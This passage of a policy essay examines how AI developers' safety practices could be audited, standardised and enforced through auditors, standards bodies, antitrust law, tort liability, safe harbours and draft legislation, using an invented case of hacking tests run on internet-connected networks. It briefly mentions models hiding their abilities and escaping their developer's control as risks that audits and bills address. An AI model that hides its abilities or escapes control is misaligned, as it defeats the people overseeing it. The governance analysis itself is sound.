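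The Gujarat auditors also had legal pollution limits to check against, which a change in how auditors are paid cannot provide. The experiment made their findings on compliance with those limits more honest, but it did not test whether the limits were strict enough. If the same reforms were applied to AI, auditors would report more truthfully on whether developers kept their policies, and all five developers in the example would still pass.

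Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would have this limitation too. It proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. This is a sensible way to expose false assurances, such as a false claim that a developer's models can't escape from a test. But if a developer makes no claim about its test networks, the auditor has nothing to check, so the scheme needs somebody else to decide which claims developers must make.

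### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised safety evaluators employed only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI. They put Apollo Research at about 15 to 20 staff and METR at 21 to 50. The six people Apollo had at OpenAI would have been at least 30% of Apollo's staff. METR now has staff at Anthropic and a pilot at OpenAI. Six companies need auditors by the end of December.

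The European code of practice expects companies to have independent outside evaluations, but because of the shortage of qualified assessors, a company that cannot find one may go without.

The small number of clients also makes ordinary independence rules hard to apply. In other fields, regulators often worry once a single client provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm whose only clients were five equally large frontier developers would get 20% of its fees from each. It could reduce that share by also auditing other companies, such as banks that use AI, but this would take some of its scarce experts away from auditing the developers.

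People who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have often worked at a developer or could get a job there. Former employees may still own shares, which can be hard to sell because several developers have been private companies. Auditors who hope to work for a developer may also be reluctant to offend it. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and requiring a cooling-off period between jobs. Where a long period would exclude too many experts, they would let recent employees do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

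These rules may exclude the person who knows where a developer's weaknesses are, because that person may have left the developer only last month. Letting such people advise while someone else signs the conclusion seems a reasonable compromise. Brundage and colleagues also propose training academics, many of whom have the technical skills and no ties to a developer.

An ordinary security engineer can check whether a test network reaches the internet, but estimating whether a model is hiding its abilities takes specialised knowledge. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said after Anthropic's announcement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Writing the simpler checks down as repeatable tests would free the few specialists for the harder questions.

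### What developers may keep secret

Developers have good reasons to keep some of an auditor's evidence from the public. Anthropic says information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive details about training and computing power. There is also a safety argument for its redactions from METR's November study. If faster AI research is dangerous, publishing the methods behind it could increase the risk that METR was assessing.

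METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so that readers could see where the gaps were. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, and endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the rest.

An outsider can read sensitive evidence without publishing it. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, publishing a summary that the auditor confirms is fair, and sending disputes over redactions to an arbitrator. OpenAI has accepted part of this for Transluce's report, but the committee that will receive the full version belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI. A regulator would be more independent, but it would have to protect the secrets it held, and holding them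 would make it another target for thieves.

Confidentiality is a much weaker reason for hiding that a basic safeguard is missing. Figures on the pace of Anthropic's research might help a rival, but disclosing that a developer runs its hacking tests on connected networks, with nobody watching, would not help anybody build a better model. It might embarrass the developer, and it might slightly help an attacker until the developer fixed the problem. An auditor could allow a few weeks for repairs and then publish, as security researchers routinely do with software flaws.

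## Whether standards bodies can condemn their own members' practice

Auditors who lack a criterion for isolated testing could use one from a standards body. If a standard required developers to isolate their hacking tests, all five developers in the invented example would fail an audit against it. But the committees that write such standards usually include people from the industry.

### How a committee makes a standard

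In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) define a standard as "merely an agreed-upon way of doing something". It can be a company's habit or a formal document, and it can be voluntary or compulsory. A consensus standard is one that a committee agrees on under published rules.

The best-known rules are those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies. Once enough countries support a proposal, a working group of experts, many of them employed by companies, writes a draft. The committee comments on it, and then all ISO member countries have twelve weeks to vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from countries that take part in the committee are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 countries vote, eight can block it. The process takes about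 three years, and members review the standard at least every five years after that.

In the United States, companies and individuals often vote directly. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards bodies there, lets no single interest group hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. Approval normally takes two-thirds of the votes. Suppose the five developers each have a seat on a committee of 15 and oppose an isolation rule. The rule would pass only if all ten other members, including customers and consultants, voted for it.

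To adopt a rule, an ISO committee needs consensus as well as enough votes. ISO defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on important points from any major interest, so the committee has to try to resolve objections. A developer can use those discussions to weaken a rule that it doesn't have the votes to defeat.

### Why a committee might never condemn its industry

The pessimistic argument has three premises. The first is that most people who know how to make frontier models safe work for the developers. The second is that the developers and their allies have enough votes to block a rule they dislike. The third is that consensus ends up close to what most firms already do, because firms object to rules that would make them spend money. If all three hold, a standard only formalizes the industry's existing practice.

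The premise about expertise is strong for training models to behave as intended but weak for isolating a network, which computer virus researchers have done for decades.

Outsiders have more formal power than the premise about votes implies, but committee work is usually unpaid and goes on for years, which a large company can afford more easily than a charity. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the members it identified on Europe's AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies. A European Ombudsman complaint file includes questions to the European Commission about the committee's range of experts and its transparency rules.

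The premise about consensus is weakest when one firm has already acted. Anthropic has already asked its outside testers to isolate their tests by default. A standard requiring isolation would cost Anthropic little extra, while a rival that had done nothing would have to spend $50 million a year, so Anthropic would have a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to vote for it. The premise holds much better in the invented example, where no firm isolates its tests. The five firms would be voting to spend a combined $250 million a year, mostly to benefit third parties.

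### Boilers and table saws

Boiler rules are the standard example of a committee raising an industry's level of safety. On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The boiler had a lap seam, a joint in which the edges of the steel plates overlap, and such seams could develop cracks that an inspector couldn't see. Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907 and then issued detailed construction rules. Other states and cities began to write their own, which meant manufacturers might have to build a different boiler for each.

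In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee to write a uniform boiler code. The society's president, Edward Meier, ran a boiler company, but only two of the committee's seven members were boiler manufacturers. The others included an insurance engineer and two professors. Manufacturers objected strongly to an early draft, and the committee held hearings and revised it. The code the society adopted in 1915 required the main seams of large boilers to have a stronger joint than the lap seam, which ruled out a design many firms had used.

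The boiler code shows that a committee with industry members can reject a common practice. But the code came ten years after the explosion, when a state had already imposed strict rules and better manufacturers were using the stronger joint. Explosions later became much rarer, though compulsory inspection and the switch from steam to electric motors also contributed.

Table-saw makers resisted a stricter safety standard for years when no law required one. Around 2000, an inventor named Stephen Gass demonstrated a device that stops a saw blade within milliseconds of touching skin. The large manufacturers didn't adopt it, so he started selling his own saws in 2004. He also tried to get the device into the American safety standard, but the standard's panel, on which the manufacturers were well represented, chose better blade guards instead.

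The manufacturers fairly objected that the device made saws more expensive and that Gass held the patents. But the US Consumer Product Safety Commission later found no discernible fall in blade injuries between 2004 and 2015, despite the new guards. In 2017 it proposed a rule that would in practice require Gass's kind of protection, but had still not finalized it eight years later. The panel had an invention, a firm selling it and tens of thousands of injuries a year to study, far more than a committee on AI catastrophes would have.

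### Who is writing standards for frontier AI

Five bodies have produced texts that frontier developers use or might use. The texts differ in who controls the wording, but all mostly prescribe a process and let the developer decide the level of safety.

| Body | Who holds the pen | What it sets | Output and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and its sister body IEC | Experts nominated by national bodies | A management process | ISO/IEC 42001, December 2023 |
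| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Experts nominated by European national bodies | Mostly processes, for high-risk uses of AI | First deadline April 2025; quality-management standard July 2026 |
| NIST, a US government agency | Agency staff, after public comment | A voluntary process | Risk framework, January 2023; second draft of guidance on misuse, January 2025 |
| Frontier Model Forum | An association of developers | Descriptions of members' practice | Report on outside assessments, August 2025 |
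| EU code of practice | Independent experts chosen by the AI Office | Mostly processes, with some minimum requirements | July 2025, about ten weeks late |

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess the risks of its AI, assign responsibilities, keep records and correct its mistakes. The company chooses its own objectives, so all five developers in the example could earn a certificate while they tested on connected networks. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025 but didn't discover until July 2026 that its hacking tests had an open internet connection.

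JTC 21 is the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, Europe's two main standards organisations. In *What happened*, the AI standards expert Adam Leon Smith attributes its delays to the complexity of the work, scarce resources and the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse committees in memory. In October 2025 the organisations agreed to speed up the work. If a draft does well in public consultation, they skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This gives opponents one less chance to block a strict standard, but anyone who thinks the draft is too weak also has to wait for the next version.

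The quality-management standard, EN 18286, was the first to benefit. The organisations adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The European Commission had to approve it between those dates. Companies that follow an approved standard are presumed to comply with the law, so the Commission first checks the standard's substance against the AI Act, as its *General FAQ* explains. This stops a committee from quietly weakening the law's requirements to match what its members already do. But EN 18286 applies to high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and does not cover how a frontier developer contains its hacking tests.

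At NIST, companies can comment but can't vote. Even so, the agency's risk framework explicitly does not set a tolerable level of risk and leaves that to each organisation. A government agency with full control of the text can avoid judging whether safeguards are adequate as easily as an industry committee can.

The Frontier Model Forum fits the pessimistic argument best. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends outside assessment "where appropriate" and mostly describes what members do or have considered. It says that these practices are not prescribed standards, which "do not exist at this time", and that without technical standards, different assessors' results are hard to compare. A record of common practice is useful, but nobody could use it to show that the practice is too lax.

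The EU code had the most independent group of authors. The AI Office appointed 13 outside experts as chairs and vice-chairs, among them the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They published three drafts and took comments from about a thousand participants, including developers, academics and civil-society groups. Nobody voted on the text, so no developer could block it.

Developers could still refuse to sign, as Meta did, and a code that no major company signed would have embarrassed the Commission. So the drafters had to consider what the companies would accept. They set a few minimums, such as requiring developers to protect unreleased models against insiders and against outside attackers who don't work for a state. But they let each developer set its own criteria for acceptable risk.

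The European Commission may be able to make the code stricter by interpreting it. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the commitment on who manages risk inside a company. The commitment covers responsibilities, resources and a "healthy risk culture", which are all matters of process. But the report compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the result into a checklist. A similar report on testing could describe how virus researchers isolate their networks, and so judge AI developers by a custom from outside their industry.

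This caution is partly excusable because, as Hurwitz and Lu observe, AI standards are arriving unusually early, before the field has stable engineering norms or much experience of accidents. The boiler committee could study thousands of explosions, but a committee that set a precise limit on catastrophic risk today would be guessing, and might lock in a bad guess. The early timing justifies being vague about alignment much more than it justifies leaving out isolation.

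### What competition law allows

A common standard is also an agreement between rivals, and American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. People who lose money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their loss. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good, but they usually judge safety standards by the "rule of reason", weighing a standard's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

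In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society (ASME) liable under antitrust law for what its volunteers had done in its name, even though it gained nothing from their actions. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low, and Hydrolevel began selling a rival device with a short time delay. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the society's boiler code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped to arrange an inquiry to ASME, and the chairman drafted a reply implying that a device with a delay was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the reply to turn customers against Hydrolevel.

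In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the National Electrical Code. An expert panel had approved plastic, but the steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association that publishes the code and vote at its annual meeting, where plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The court held that Allied Tube could be liable although it had followed the association's rules. It described a product standard as "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products", but said standards can still help competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure stops self-interested members from biasing the result.

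In both cases, a company used a safety standard to shut out a competitor. Neither decision stops a fair committee from adopting a strict rule, but both complicate the most promising route to one, which is support from a developer that already isolates its tests. That developer has a reason to back a rule that raises its rivals' costs, and a rival could accuse it of doing what McDonnell & Miller did. The best defence would be a committee that outsiders helped to run and evidence that isolation works.

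Antitrust law can also punish an industry for agreeing to be less careful. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to hold back pollution controls, partly by agreeing that none would install them before the others. The companies settled without admitting to the conspiracy. If frontier developers agreed that none of them would isolate tests until all did, they would risk a similar case.

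### The slowdown suit and the request for a waiver

The current dispute began with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argued that the Hugging Face intrusion was more than one company's failure and that every frontier developer should act as if it had happened to them. He proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, and warned that some of this would be "legally challenging". He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption.

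Six days after the essay, on 18 September, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies' leaders agreed in public to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about the waiver and Altman's reply. The subscribers would have to prove an actual agreement, and it may not be enough that several executives endorsed an idea on the same day.

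According to Huamani, the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. On their theory, then, each developer could isolate its tests on its own, and all of them could lobby for a law requiring isolation.

The waiver has met hostility in Washington. Some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for regulation and exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls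 AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). That report describes AI companies as seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, much more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

### A real obstacle or an excuse

Most antitrust experts who answered a November survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought an antitrust exemption unnecessary for agreements between AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new abilities. The most common answer, reported in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), was that Congress should not create an exemption but that guidance from the agencies would help. One respondent thought a standards organisation could deal with safety under current law. Another recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The panel was small and the question was about slowdowns, so the survey is only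 indirect evidence about ordinary safety standards.

One respondent raised a more serious difficulty. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. On that reasoning, developers could not defend an illegal slowdown by showing that it made a catastrophe less likely. Nor could they cite the $500 million a year that isolation saves the public in the invented example, since most of that benefit goes to strangers and has nothing to do with competition.

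Developers would rarely need that defence for an isolation standard, though. The plaintiff would first have to show that the standard harmed competition, and isolation doesn't fix prices, limit what a developer may sell or keep any firm out of the market. Its main effect is to add $50 million to each firm's costs. Developers would have a weaker case if they also agreed to boycott anybody who didn't comply.

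The fear is justified for an agreement on pace. Suppose 50 million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and a jury decides that a slowdown made their subscriptions 5% less valuable. They would have lost $600 million a year, and the companies would owe triple that, $1.8 billion. Even with a one-in-twenty chance of losing, the companies' expected cost would be $90 million. A standard that barred every developer from releasing a model until it passed a certain test falls in between, because it could both protect the public and delay new products.

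Existing law also offers some protection. A 2004 statute requires courts to judge the work of standards organisations by the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss if the organisation notifies the government in advance. The statute protects the organisation but not the companies on its committees, so those companies still have some reason to worry. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller nevertheless argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the talk of a waiver suggests. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) go further and call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

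That seems unfair to Amodei, whose legal worry about an agreement on pace was well founded, as the lawsuit showed within a week. But antitrust law is a poor explanation for the lack of a strict standard on testing. The Frontier Model Forum's members have compared their safety practices since 2023. Smith attributes the delays in Europe to complexity, resources and consensus. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp points out in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026) that many private organisations already set safety standards in advance, for products ranging from building materials to electronics.

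Official guidance is thin. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission last issued guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. They were still working on new ones in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked experts what the guidelines should cover. But companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, and the department answers in a business review letter. The letter doesn't stop private lawsuits. The developers could still easily find out how much of the fear is justified by sending the department a two-page standard on isolating hacking tests and asking whether it objects.

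## How one body's finding gains force through another

A finding by a body with no power of its own can bind developers once a more powerful body uses it. If a standards body published that two-page rule on isolating hacking tests, it could not inspect developers' networks or fine those that ignored the rule. But a victim's lawyer could show the rule to a jury, an insurer could ask applicants whether they follow it, and a legislature could copy it into a statute. The law can also bar the other bodies from asking whether safeguards were good enough once one body has approved them.

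### A written standard in front of a jury

Hurwitz and Lu reviewed 107 reported US decisions that discussed industry standards. A party almost never won just by meeting a standard and rarely lost just by falling short of one. Hurwitz and Lu found the cases by keyword search and drafted the survey partly with ChatGPT, and some of the survey's citations conflict, so it is a better guide to the range of outcomes than to how common each one is.

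In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022), a federal court in Georgia let the jury hear about ISO standards, partly because ISO's process for writing them made them trustworthy. But the court treated them as one factor among several and would not tell the jury that breaking one was automatically negligent.

A written standard can help a victim who argues that a whole industry does too little. In *Howard v. Omni Hotels* (2012), according to the survey, the plaintiff lost before trial because an expert offered only a personal opinion that higher standards were warranted. A plaintiff whose expert says every developer should isolate its tests risks the same result until a respected body puts that requirement in writing.

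A standard's date limits what it can prove. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), the court allowed an expert to show that a safer design had been possible by citing a standard published after the defendant built its machine. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), a court refused to accept a 1975 standard as proof of what the industry knew in 1974. An isolation standard published in 2027 could therefore help the victim of a 2026 test prove that isolation was feasible, but not that developers already knew they needed it.

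Developers can also use standards to defend themselves. Compliance is usually evidence of care, and several courts in the survey refused to allow punitive damages against firms that had complied. A weak AI standard could therefore undermine Weil's plan for punitive damages. Plaintiffs can answer that the standard is too lax or that the industry controlled the committee that wrote it. In Pennsylvania, a manufacturer accused of a defective design can't use its compliance as a defence, because the state's courts think this evidence distracts the jury from the product.

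### When breaking a statute is negligence in itself

Violating a statute can establish negligence, a question that a voluntary standard leaves to the jury. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy at night without the lights required by law was negligence, not merely evidence of it. This rule, called negligence per se, generally applies if the legislature meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred.

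If a statute required isolation and a developer ignored it, the victim would not need the Hand formula, because the legislature would already have decided that isolation was worth $50 million a year. The jury would mainly have to decide whether the breach caused the harm.

Most current AI laws are too loose or procedural to work this way. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), the same New York court held that practising medicine without a licence did not prove that the defendant had treated his patient carelessly. Similarly, a developer's failure to publish the safety framework that California requires doesn't show how it ran its tests. The duty to follow the framework comes closer to working this way if the framework promises isolation, though a judge might hesitate to treat a developer's own promise as if it were legislation.

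In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), the court treated industry standards and the utility's own standards as evidence of negligence, but the breach of a federal permit supported a finding of negligence per se.

### An audit report that reaches someone with power

A developer's auditor normally owes it confidentiality, so an adverse report may reach only the board. A law can require the auditor to send serious findings to a regulator. The regulator then knows what to investigate, and the developer can no longer claim that nobody had warned it.

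An insurer can learn of the same finding by asking the developer. A developer that hid an adverse audit when it applied for cover could lose its policy, much as International Control Services lost its cyber policy after misdescribing its password and log-in security. The developer then has a reason to fix the problem even if the public never hears of it.

A plaintiff can usually obtain the report through discovery. Even if the judge doesn't accept it as proof that the tests were unsafe, it may show that the developer knew of the danger before the accident, which would make punitive damages easier to win.

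That gives developers a reason to avoid audits, or to have their lawyers commission them and claim that the results are privileged, as companies have often done after cyberattacks. If the law required audits, developers could not lawfully avoid them, and the claim of privilege would be harder to defend, particularly if the report had to go to a regulator.

### A public promise that becomes enforceable

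Most developers publish safety promises, and consumer-protection law can punish them for breaking those promises even if no AI law required them. In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption that it did not provide. Under the settlement, Zoom had to run a security programme and have an independent assessor check it every two years.

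Investors can rely on such promises too. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to break into its customers' networks. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case but allowed a fraud claim over the security statement on the company's website. The complaint had described passwords and access controls much weaker than the statement suggested. The commission dropped the case in November 2025.

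The rules are stricter when a company sells shares to the public. Investors can recover losses caused by an important false statement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A developer that wrongly said in those documents that it isolated its tests could owe investors money even if its managers believed the statement.

These laws concern whether a company told the truth, so they produce conformity findings and give lawyers a reason to delete specific promises. Courts usually treat a phrase such as "we take safety seriously" as too vague to sue over. A regulator or auditor can make the laws more useful by requiring each developer to state whether it isolates its tests. A developer that doesn't must then admit it, start isolating them or risk liability for a false statement.

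### When compliance closes the question

Legislatures sometimes give compliance more weight than courts would. Texas presumes that a carmaker is not liable for a design that met the federal safety standard for the risk in question. In *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021), a Texas court let a family rebut the presumption with evidence that a federal standard was inadequate to protect the public. The family had the burden of proof, but the jury could still find the standard too weak.

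A safe harbour shields a firm from liability if it meets a stated condition. A 2018 Ohio law gives businesses that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework a defence to negligence claims over a data breach. Michigan went further for medicines, and for almost three decades a drug company there was generally not liable for a drug that the federal Food and Drug Administration had approved, unless the company had misled or bribed the agency. When Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because of heart risks, patients in Michigan largely could not sue. The state repealed this protection in 2023.

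Federal law can also override, or pre-empt, state law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a 1987 Honda argued that the company should have fitted an airbag. The Supreme Court rejected her claim 5–4, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several protective devices, and a verdict requiring airbags would have defeated that plan. But in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the court allowed a suit over a boat engine without a propeller guard, even though the Coast Guard had considered requiring guards and decided not to.

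On this reasoning, if a federal agency merely declined to require isolation, a state jury could still require it. If the agency deliberately let developers choose between isolation and live monitoring, a developer would have a much better argument that a jury could not take that choice away.

### Ball's proposal

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy researcher Dean Ball proposes a safe harbour for AI developers that accept closer oversight. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort suits over harm caused by customers who misused their models.

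His argument depends partly on the premise that lawsuits come too late and put technical questions to people who can't answer them. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, says that AI will have changed so much by the time of a trial that companies will probably learn nothing from the verdict about what care they should take. This is plausible for a dispute over how best to train a model, but less so for one over network isolation, which is much older than frontier AI and which a jury can understand.

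Ball also argues that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly and be vulnerable to political pressure. OSHA's outdated exposure limits and the Fable 5 shutdown give his argument some support. He prefers competing private bodies because nobody yet knows the best way to oversee AI, and competition lets them try different technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

But certifiers that compete for developers' business can also compete by requiring less of them. Gujarat's auditors gave factories the results they wanted when the factories chose and paid them. Ball expects this problem, and the proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom and government oversight of the certifiers.

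Another limit is that certification is voluntary, so certifiers can demand only about as much as the liability shield is worth to developers. A developer that expects misuse claims to cost it $30 million a year won't spend $50 million a year meeting a certifier's extra demands to avoid them, unless the certificate also wins it customers or goodwill. For the largest harms, the shield may be worth very little, because a developer can't lose more than it owns.

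Critics object that a certificate leaves a developer with no legal reason to do more about misuse than the certifier asks. An uncertified developer that meets the industry's standard must still worry that a jury will reject the standard, as Hand rejected the tug owners' custom. If every developer holds a certificate and the criteria are too weak, no victim of misuse can get a court to find them inadequate.

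Supporters can reply that the minimum would be higher than what developers do now, and that certifiers could raise it every few months. They can also say that the protection that critics fear losing is still mostly theoretical, since no US court has yet found frontier developers' customary safeguards inadequate. A developer would also remain liable for its own accidents, because the shield covers only customers' misuse.

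The reply is reasonable if the government regularly checks whether the certifiers' criteria are strict enough and withdraws authority from certifiers whose criteria are too lenient. But then the government makes the adequacy finding instead of a jury, and developers will lobby it. A presumption like the Texas one would be safer, since careful developers would still gain some protection and a victim could still challenge the criteria.

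### What became of SB 813

California considered a broader liability shield than Ball's. The first version of SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have given civil immunity for harms caused by a certified AI model or application, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The attorney general would have chosen the private certifiers. McNerney's office stressed that the certifiers' standards would be public and voluntary, and that a developer could lose its certificate if it stopped meeting them.

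By May 2025, the bill had reduced the legal protection from certification to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A January 2026 version set up a state commission on AI standards and safety and "independent verification organizations". The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source.

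California's SB 813 passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate by 39 to 0 on 30 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. It became law on 9 September. The summary in MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) describes a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks and mentions no liability shield. Without a shield, a favourable assessment would normally be evidence of care that a jury could reject, and an unfavourable one could support a victim's claim.

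Texas has adopted a narrower safe harbour in an AI law in force since January 2026. A company has a defence against the state if it discovers its own violation through testing, or if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's AI risk framework or a similar one. Because NIST's framework sets no tolerable level of risk, a company can qualify for either defence without anyone deciding whether its safeguards are adequate.

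### Federal attempts to override the states

Federal pre-emption could remove a state's power to judge AI safeguards. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself.

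The next attempt to block state AI laws included federal rules in exchange. A bipartisan House draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while barring states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft appears to be the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. That bill would override state laws on frontier AI, including California's and New York's, but also set standards and licensing requirements for outside evaluators of developers.

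Trading state powers for federal rules protects the public only if the federal rules are at least as good. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly says that Congress should not pre-empt state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals.

### The Anthropic draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

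The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in a federal court, and the draft bill would bar any other agency from suspending a model. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

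The draft gives audits one route to a powerful body, because evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. But they could certify themselves as qualified, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The policy lawyer Charlie Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim adds that the department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so no federal agency could turn a finding about one developer into a rule for all developers.

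This bill would pose little threat to the five developers in the invented example. A trillion-dollar loss is a thousand times the damage threshold, but it is hard to call a loss imminent when its yearly chance is 0.02%. Commerce would probably lose, even though the tests cost the public an average of $200 million a year per firm.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the draft. Cimino said that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, that courts could act quickly in an emergency, and that the government would keep its export controls and other national-security powers. The concern about abuse is fair, given the Commerce Department's sudden order against Anthropic in June. Mowshowitz replies that some AI disasters would be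 irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a law could allow a short emergency halt and require a judge to review it within days.

Cimino also said that the draft preserved state common law on liability, so victims could still sue for damages. But Hashim reports that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. States would lose a remedy that could prevent a catastrophe and be left with damages, which work worst in that case because they come afterwards, from a company that may not have the money. The draft would probably rule out much of the order that four nonprofits sought from a court a month later.

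After days of criticism, Anthropic said its wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. According to Cimino, the new text would make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

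### An audit that leads to isolation

Suppose an auditor tells one of the five developers that connected testing is inadequate for anyone who puts the yearly risk of catastrophe above one in 10,000. The developer has $100 billion. If courts made it pay for all the harm it caused, up to that amount, isolation would save it $10 million a year in expected damages for a catastrophe and $8 million for ordinary intrusions. Isolation costs $32 million a year more than it would save, so the developer does not act on the report.

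Now suppose the law requires the auditor to send the report to a regulator that can fine the developer $600 million. If the report raises the yearly chance of that fine by more than about 5.3 percentage points, and isolation would remove that extra risk, the developer saves money by isolating its tests. The other four developers test the same way, so they have reason to expect the same treatment.

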